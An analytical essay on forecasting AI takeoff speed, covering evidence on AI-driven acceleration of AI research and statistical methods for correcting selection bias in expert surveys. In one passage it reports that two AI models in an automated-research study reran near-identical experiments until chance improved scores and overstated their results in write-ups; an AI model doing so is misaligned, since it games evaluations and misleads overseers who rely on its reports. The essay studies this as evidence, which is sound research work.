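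Few of economists' forecasts about AI have been scored, and the period covered by their growth forecasts for 2025–29 won't end for years. One scored forecast concerned a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced software developers. Economists predicted that AI tools would cut the time the developers needed for a task by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The tools increased it by 19%. The result shows that economists, like machine-learning specialists, can overestimate AI, but it is a poor guide to what AI coding tools can do now because they have improved a great deal since the trial.

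Apart from the *AI 2027* coding forecast, the errors vary more by type of task than by forecasting group. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on tests whose answers a computer can check, and to overestimate it on ordinary work and physical tasks.

### From benchmarks to takeoff speed

A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is weak evidence of good judgement about takeoff. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks AI can complete. *AI 2027* extended METR's task-length trend to estimate when AI would surpass human coders. Someone can forecast next year's scores well by extending a trend without knowing whether it will steepen once AI does the research.

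Believers in fast and slow takeoff may also agree about everything before takeoff starts, and if so, their records up to then can't show which group is right. The METR pilot's question about a threefold acceleration in AI progress is more relevant, but its deadline is two years away. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. That question is about timelines, so its outcome would be little evidence of who was right on takeoff.

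### Is AI progress speeding up?

The most direct investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public evidence is limited. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own capability index. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence of this. Mowshowitz reports METR's broader estimate that progress was twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

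Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the fast-takeoff reading. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning models later than OpenAI. These models train heavily on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced them, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If the whole industry had sped up both times, it would now be moving four times as fast as before, but each company has sped up only once. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models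 on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

A one-off improvement in training would leave progress at about twice its old pace, while a feedback loop would keep increasing that pace. About a year of data from one company is too little to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI's pretraining data appear to show a much larger change. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

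But the old pace was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on one of these stages, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

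gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sharp bend in the curve without any help from AI researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI progress as a whole has sped up.

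Several of these doubts came from LessWrong users and from Ord, who has long warned of existential risk from AI. This is some evidence against the complaint that people close to AI safety don't look for counterarguments, at least when there are new data to argue about.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a slower takeoff. Owen and Bye gave two AI models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a way of improving a language model after pretraining. The target was the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results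 in their write-ups.

Two newer models did not match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. But the human method was a published success, and many human teams with the same resources would presumably fail to match it too. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

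Other tests of research judgement support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though some of their other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

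AI could double the pace of research and still fail such tests. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on coding and running experiments, and the other half on choosing ideas and judging results. If AI did the first half instantly and people did the second at their old speed, the project would take half as long, and faster coding could not shorten it further. A doubling is therefore consistent with a takeoff that stalls because AI lacks good judgement, or one that speeds up sharply once AI acquires it.

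### Errors that every group shares

Comparing groups can reveal a bias that only some of them have, but not one they all share. All four AI results in the tournament happened, yet any weighted average of the two groups' probabilities for them falls between 9.7% and 24.6%. Even a perfect correction for who became an expert and who became a superforecaster would therefore have left the forecast below 25%.

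The groups are likely to share errors because they rely on much of the same evidence, including public benchmarks, past trends and often one another's forecasts. Most also lack evidence that AI companies keep private, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. If that material contains strong signs of a feedback loop or a bottleneck, economists, superforecasters and most safety researchers could all be wrong about takeoff for the same reason.

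Past errors don't show whether a shared error about takeoff would be an overestimate or an underestimate. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green hydrogen. Economists and machine-learning specialists both overestimated how much coding tools would help developers in early 2025.

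## How to correct for selection

Correcting for selection means estimating what a whole population thinks from data that cover only part of it. It cannot remove an error that every group shares. The methods differ in how much they assume about the missing opinions. The one that assumes least gives ranges too wide for most purposes, and narrowing them requires assuming more.

Some of the people whose views are missing received a survey and ignored it, while others never entered the field or have left it. Survey researchers use bounds, reweighting and randomised payments to correct only for people who ignored a survey. Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show what machine-learning researchers or economists think now, which may differ from what people would think if everyone studied takeoff.

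### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that needs no assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who hold a view, and *q* the unknown share among everyone else. Then

population share = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

The population share is lowest when *q*, the share of nonrespondents who hold the view, is 0 and highest when it is 1. If 15% of people respond and half of them hold the view, the population share lies between 7.5% and 92.5%. In ESPAI, 53% of respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance, so the limits are 8% and 93%.

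The distance between the limits is 1 − *r*, so a bigger survey doesn't narrow the gap unless a larger fraction of people answer it. ESPAI had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, but its response rate fell from 17% to 15%, so its limits became slightly wider. In the economists' study, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and 147 completed the survey. If half of those 147 held some view, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

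Bounds become useful when few people are missing. LEAP recruited 60 of the 67 superforecasters it invited, so a view held by half of the 60 must be held by between 45% and 55% of all 67. AI Impacts used the same reasoning to check whether people who abandoned the 2023 survey could have distorted its results on extinction. Even if the 5% who left early were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%.

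The method also works for medians, but only if more than half of the people respond. Karger and colleagues contacted 54 superforecasters, and 38 finished. If the other 16 had all given very low answers, the median would have fallen to about the 30th percentile of the answers received. If they had all given very high ones, it would have risen to about the 72nd. The middle half of the answers received put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 between 5% and 15%, so the median for all 54 must also lie in that range. The method doesn't work for the economists, because so few responded that the median of everyone contacted could be any number.

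A modest assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. If believers are at least as likely to answer as doubters, their share of the population can't exceed their share of respondents, and the range in the first example shrinks from 7.5–92.5% to 7.5–50%. If non-respondents instead differ from respondents by at most 20 percentage points, the range is 33–67%. Both are reasonable guesses for a survey about AI progress, but neither can be checked against the survey's answers.

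### Reweighting on known traits

Reweighting uses facts about everyone invited, such as their age or where they work. The researcher finds which groups are underrepresented among respondents and counts their answers more heavily. This assumes that, among people with the same traits, those who answered think like those who didn't.

Karger and colleagues weighted their economists by experience and continent. Economists with more than 20 years of experience made up 26% of participants, compared with 57% of the invitation list. Those with at most ten years made up 31% of participants and 15% of the list. Correcting for experience alone would give each economist in the most experienced group a weight of 2.2 and each in the least experienced group a weight of about 0.5, so a forecast from the former would count about 4.5 times as much as one from the latter. Similarly, correcting for continent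 would give North Americans a weight of 1.6 and Europeans 0.7.

Correcting for experience and then for continent doesn't quite work, because adjusting for continent disturbs the balance of experience. The researchers used raking, which adjusts for each trait in turn and repeats until the sample matches the list on both. The largest weight was 12.9 times the smallest, and one economist accounted for about 6% of the total weight, more than four times an equal share.

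The weights lowered the median growth forecasts under rapid AI progress by 0.2 percentage points for 2025–29 and by 0.5 points for 2045–49. In the same scenario, they lowered the median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 from 58% to 55%. Since the starting point was 62.6%, the expected fall grew from 4.6 percentage points to 7.6. Karger and colleagues describe the overall effect of reweighting as minimal, which is fair compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty but understates the change in the labour force forecast. The results also don't clearly show whether the missing economists were more sceptical, since the same weights pointed towards both slower growth and fewer people working.

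Reweighting fails when belief itself affects who responds. Suppose researchers invite 500 senior and 500 junior economists, and 20% of each group are believers. If 30% of believers and 10% of doubters respond, each group returns 30 answers from believers and 40 from doubters. Believers make up 43% of respondents in both groups, so the estimate will be 43% however the researchers weight the groups.

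Weighting can even make the answer worse. Suppose instead that 20% of junior economists respond, whatever they believe. Senior economists are busy and respond only if the subject interests them, so 15% of believers and 5% of doubters respond. The unweighted share of believers is 26%. Weighting senior economists correctly raises it to 31%, further from the true share of 20%, because it gives more influence to the group with the worse selection problem.

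Weighting on traits more closely related to belief should work better. Karger and colleagues knew which economists worked on AI, and those economists were overrepresented, but the sample was too small to weight on every trait. The two prominent economists in the final sample would have had to represent 11% of the invitation list, so their opinions would have had a large effect on the result.

### Randomised payments

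Researchers can learn something about reluctant respondents by randomly varying how much money they offer people to take part. Before the offer, the groups differ only by chance. If more people respond in the group offered more money, and the average opinion of its respondents differs from that of the other group's, the extra respondents probably think differently from those who would have answered anyway.

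Suppose researchers invite two random groups of 1,000 people to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, and offer to pay only one group. In the unpaid group, 100 people respond and their average answer is 40%. In the paid group, 200 respond and the average is 35%. If payment puts nobody off and doesn't change anyone's answer, the paid respondents include the equivalent of the 100 unpaid respondents plus 100 people who respond only when paid. Those additional 100 must average 30% to bring the overall average down to 35%.

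Grace and colleagues cite a finding by Marinescu and colleagues that incentives can reduce bias in online reviews of employers. People who love or hate their jobs may write a review without an incentive, but people with milder opinions need one. Surveys about AI could have a similar problem if people with the strongest opinions are the most willing to answer without payment.

The 2023 ESPAI began with a suitable experiment. According to AI Impacts, the team put its email list in random order and offered payment to the first 1,003 people but not to the next 1,003. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so the team decided to pay everyone, including people in the unpaid group. Neither Grace and colleagues' preprint nor AI Impacts' page on the survey gives the response rates or answers for each group. Anyone could compare the groups if the anonymised answers published by AI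 Impacts record which group each person was in. The comparison would be clean only for replies from the first few days, before the unpaid group got the same offer.

That comparison could provide some evidence about extinction risk but almost none about takeoff, because only about 11% of respondents saw the question on the intelligence explosion argument. If 100 unpaid and 200 paid people had responded, about 11 unpaid and 22 paid respondents would have answered it.

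Paying some people much more than $50, as Grace suggests, would give a stronger test. Offering $500 to 1,000 people would cost $200,000 if 40% accepted, about twice what AI Impacts spent on payments for the 2023 survey. All 1,000 would need to see the takeoff questions. Money might not persuade people who object to the survey itself, such as the researchers who told Scientific American that they disliked its premises. Generous pay also doesn't guarantee a good response rate. Few experts finished the economists' study despite its hourly pay, though it was far longer than ESPAI.

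### Selection models

Most people don't respond even in a successful payment experiment. In the example above, 80% of the paid group never answered, so the population estimate depends on how their opinions compare with those of the people who did.

If nonrespondents resemble the reluctant respondents, the population average is 31%. If the average instead keeps falling at the same pace among increasingly reluctant people until it reaches zero, the population average is 10%.

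Selection models replace these guesses with an explicit assumption about how belief and willingness to respond are related. In a well-known version by the economist James Heckman, both follow bell curves and may be correlated. The average answer among respondents is then

respondents' average = population average + *c* × *m*

Here *m* is how far the respondents' average willingness to answer exceeds the population's, in standard deviations, and *c* measures how strongly willingness is associated with belief. When the most willing 10% respond, *m* is 1.755. When the most willing 20% respond, it is 1.400. The two groups' average answers differ by 5 percentage points and their values of *m* differ by 0.355, so *c* is 5 divided by 0.355, or about 14.1. The population average is therefore 40 − 14.1 × 1.755, or about 15%.

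A 5-point gap between the groups produced a 25-point correction, so any error in the gap is also multiplied by five. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, groups of 100 and 200 respondents give a 95% interval from zero to about 41%. This interval doesn't include the uncertainty from assuming a bell curve, because we can't use respondents' answers to check whether the curve has the right shape among people who never respond.

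Deniz Dutz, Ingrid Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested these methods in *Selection in Surveys*, using a Norwegian survey about work during the Covid pandemic. The survey assigned payments at random, and government records showed the true outcomes for people who hadn't answered. The researchers found a large bias even after adjusting for known traits. Worst-case bounds and standard selection models gave results that were either too wide to be useful or far from the truth.

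Dutz and colleagues got better results by separating people who declined the survey from people who never saw the invitation. This distinction could matter for ESPAI, since 15,189 of the 18,459 people contacted never opened the survey. Suppose that 60% of those contacted never noticed the emails, for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. The response rate among the rest would be 37.5%. If half the respondents held a view, the share of everyone contacted who held it would then be between 19% and 81%, instead of between 7.5% and 92.5%. But no government database records what machine-learning researchers believe about takeoff, so nobody could check the corrected figure against one, as Dutz and colleagues did.

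### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer would change if selection were weak, moderate or strong, without estimating how strong it is. This is easy with the odds formula, in which a field's odds are the population's odds multiplied by the entry ratio. Dividing the field's odds by an assumed entry ratio corrects for who enters the field.

Suppose 60% of AI safety researchers and 5% of economists expect a fast takeoff. These figures are invented because no one has surveyed representative samples of both groups with the same question about takeoff. Correcting the safety researchers' figure means converting 60% into odds of 1.5, dividing by the entry ratio and converting back into a percentage. Economics instead selects for doubters, so the correction multiplies economists' odds by how many times more likely doubters are than believers to enter economics and stay.

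| Strength of selection | Safety researchers' 60% becomes | Economists' 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 5.3 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 34% |

With ratios between 3 and 10, the corrected ranges are 13–33% for safety researchers and 14–34% for economists. The two corrected figures agree at about 22% when the ratio is 5.3, but this is no evidence that 5.3 is correct, because a strong enough correction will make any two percentages strictly between 0 and 100 meet. The agreement therefore doesn't show that selection explains the whole disagreement, or that about 22% of informed people would expect a fast takeoff. If the starting figures had been 80% and 1%, the same ratios would have given 29–57% for safety researchers and 3–9% for economists, and the ranges wouldn't have overlapped.

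There is also no reason for the two groups to have the same ratio. If 5% of a profession of 20,000 economists were believers, there would be 1,000 of them. If no doubters had left, a ratio of 10 would mean that another 9,000 believers had left or never joined, many more than AI safety could have absorbed. Some could have gone into other work, and some economists may be believers who hide their views, but a ratio near 10 is much harder to defend for a large profession than for a small field that believers have a special reason to join.

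For survey responses, the plausible ratios are lower still. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 ESPAI results, thought that a threefold selection effect was implausibly large and that even a twofold one would be surprising. The invitation described the subject only as progress in AI, and the commenter saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect so strongly who answered. The commenter was judging from typical correlations in other subjects, but the conclusion seems reasonable for a 16-minute survey. Beliefs could have a far larger effect on who enters a field, because a career is a much bigger commitment.

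It is often more useful to calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For ESPAI's 53% to fall to 25%, believers would have to be 3.4 times as likely to respond as doubters. If the commenter is right that even a ratio of 2 would be surprising, at least a quarter of the researchers contacted probably give the intelligence explosion argument an even chance or better. For the invented 60% for safety researchers to fall to 10%, the entry ratio would have to be 13.5. That is high, but a little below the figure of about 15 for theists entering philosophy of religion, which assumes that studying the field changed nobody's mind.

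All of these corrections assume that selection explains the whole difference between a field and the population. If study also changes people's minds, dividing by the entry ratio removes some of what they learned. Suppose that 20% of a population are believers, that the entry ratio is 3, and that study persuades 30% of the doubters who enter. Believers make up 43% of the field at first and 60% after study. Dividing the final odds by 3 gives 33%, which is higher than the 20% who currently believe but lower than the 44% who would believe if everyone studied and responded likewise. The correction therefore goes too far for someone who wants to know what informed people would think.

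### Paying a random sample to study takeoff

The existing data can't separate selection from learning, so better evidence would require new studies. The most direct approach is to pick people at random from a profession, pay them to study takeoff, and see what they conclude. Panels so far have either recruited people partly for their opinions, forecasting record or prominence, or asked them to do much less study than this approach would.

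Researchers would first ask everyone in the sample a one-minute question about takeoff, to learn the initial views of most people who then refused the longer task. A random half of those who accepted the task would begin studying, and the others would wait. Both groups would answer the same questions at the start and the end. The waiting group's answers would show how much news about AI had changed opinions, an effect that the 2023 adversarial collaboration couldn't separate from the effect of its discussions.

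Suppose each group has 300 people and starts with 20% believers. If the share rises to 35% among those who study and 25% among those who wait, studying accounts for about 10 percentage points of the rise, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the adversarial collaboration. Paying everyone in the study group $100 an hour for that long would cost $2.4 million.

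The design would still have selection effects if many people refused or dropped out. With 60% taking part, worst-case bounds would be 40 points wide, though the one-minute question would let the organisers compare refusers with participants. The result would also depend on what participants read. If the organisers chose only strong arguments for a fast takeoff, a random sample would show that those arguments are persuasive, not that they are right. People from each side could choose one half of the reading and answer questions about it.

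### Following people into and out of a field

Researchers could also record what people believe before they choose a career. They could survey computer science and economics students every year, then keep in touch with them whatever they went on to do. This would measure the entry ratio directly and show how opinions changed afterwards, including among people who left.

Suppose a survey of 2,000 students finds 400 believers and 1,600 doubters. Then 10% of the believers (40) and 1% of the doubters (16) enter AI safety, so the entry ratio is 10 and believers make up 71% of the entrants. Five years later, six of these believers have become doubters and six of the doubters have become believers. The share of believers is still 71%, so a survey of the field would find no change, even though 15% of the believers and 37.5% of the doubters changed their minds. If all 2,000 students had studied AI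 safety and changed their minds at the same rates, 47% would now be believers.

The 37.5% comes from only 16 people, so a useful study would need far more students or many years of data. The doubters who chose AI safety may also have been unusually open to persuasion. Training programmes with more qualified applicants than places could help by choosing among them by lottery. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so a later difference in their views would be an effect of the programme. That effect could come from good arguments or from wanting to fit in, and it might not be the same for people who would never apply.

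### Commissioning doubters

Paying for reviews is cheaper than either of these designs and addresses the lack of people looking for counterarguments. Open Philanthropy's reviews of Carlsmith's report are a partial model, though some reviewers already worked on the subject. A stronger version would recruit capable people who had dismissed fast takeoff and never written about it, such as growth economists or chip engineers. The funder would pay them regardless of their conclusions and promise in advance that their reviews would be published. Believers in fast takeoff would then reply, and other believers would review the best sceptical work on the same terms.

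In the earlier example of an uneven search, six good arguments existed on each side, but a reader found 4.8 for a fast takeoff and 1.2 against, and ended up at odds of 12 to 1 in favor. If paid reviewers found half of the missing arguments against, the reader would have 4.8 for and 3.6 against, and the odds would fall to about 2.3 to 1.

Commissioned reviews can't measure how common an opinion is, because the organisers choose the reviewers. Reviewers given only a few weeks of paid work may also produce the shallow objections that the MIRI commenter complained about. Those who hope for more work might soften their criticism if the funder is known to worry about AI, so it would be better for an organisation with no position on takeoff to select and pay them.

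### Judging arguments instead of counting heads

A reader could avoid most of these corrections by judging the arguments for a fast takeoff instead of counting the experts who believe in one. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on whether the person who made it entered the field as a believer. For example, a reader can check that software progress accelerates in Chan and colleagues' simple model only if *r* is greater than 1, without knowing the researchers' motives.

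Authors select what to publish, and readers select again when they decide which arguments to look up, which to examine closely and when to stop. Suppose a reader who doubts fast takeoff finds six arguments for it and six against, with two flawed arguments on each side. The reader checks the arguments for fast takeoff carefully and rejects the two flawed ones, but accepts all six against it. If each argument doubles the odds for its side, someone who started at even odds ends at 4 to 1 against fast takeoff. Checking both sides equally would have left the odds even. A believer could make the same mistake in the other direction, and neither would notice, because every flaw they found was real.

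Readers can limit this by fixing a reading list before they begin, asking someone from each side to choose half of it, and spending the same time on each half. They can also write down in advance what result would change their minds. These steps don't help with questions that readers lack the knowledge to answer. For example, the value of *r* in Chan and colleagues' model depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and few readers can estimate that for themselves.

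On such points a reader has to rely on experts again, but can ask them narrower questions. Economists of innovation could estimate how fast research productivity falls, and chip engineers could estimate how quickly factories can expand, without anyone mentioning takeoff. Few people become chip engineers because of their views on takeoff, so selection should affect these answers much less. But the engineers' experience is of ordinary growth, and they might not know what would change if AI did most of the engineering. Someone would also have to choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers, and the people best prepared to do that have mostly chosen to work on takeoff already.
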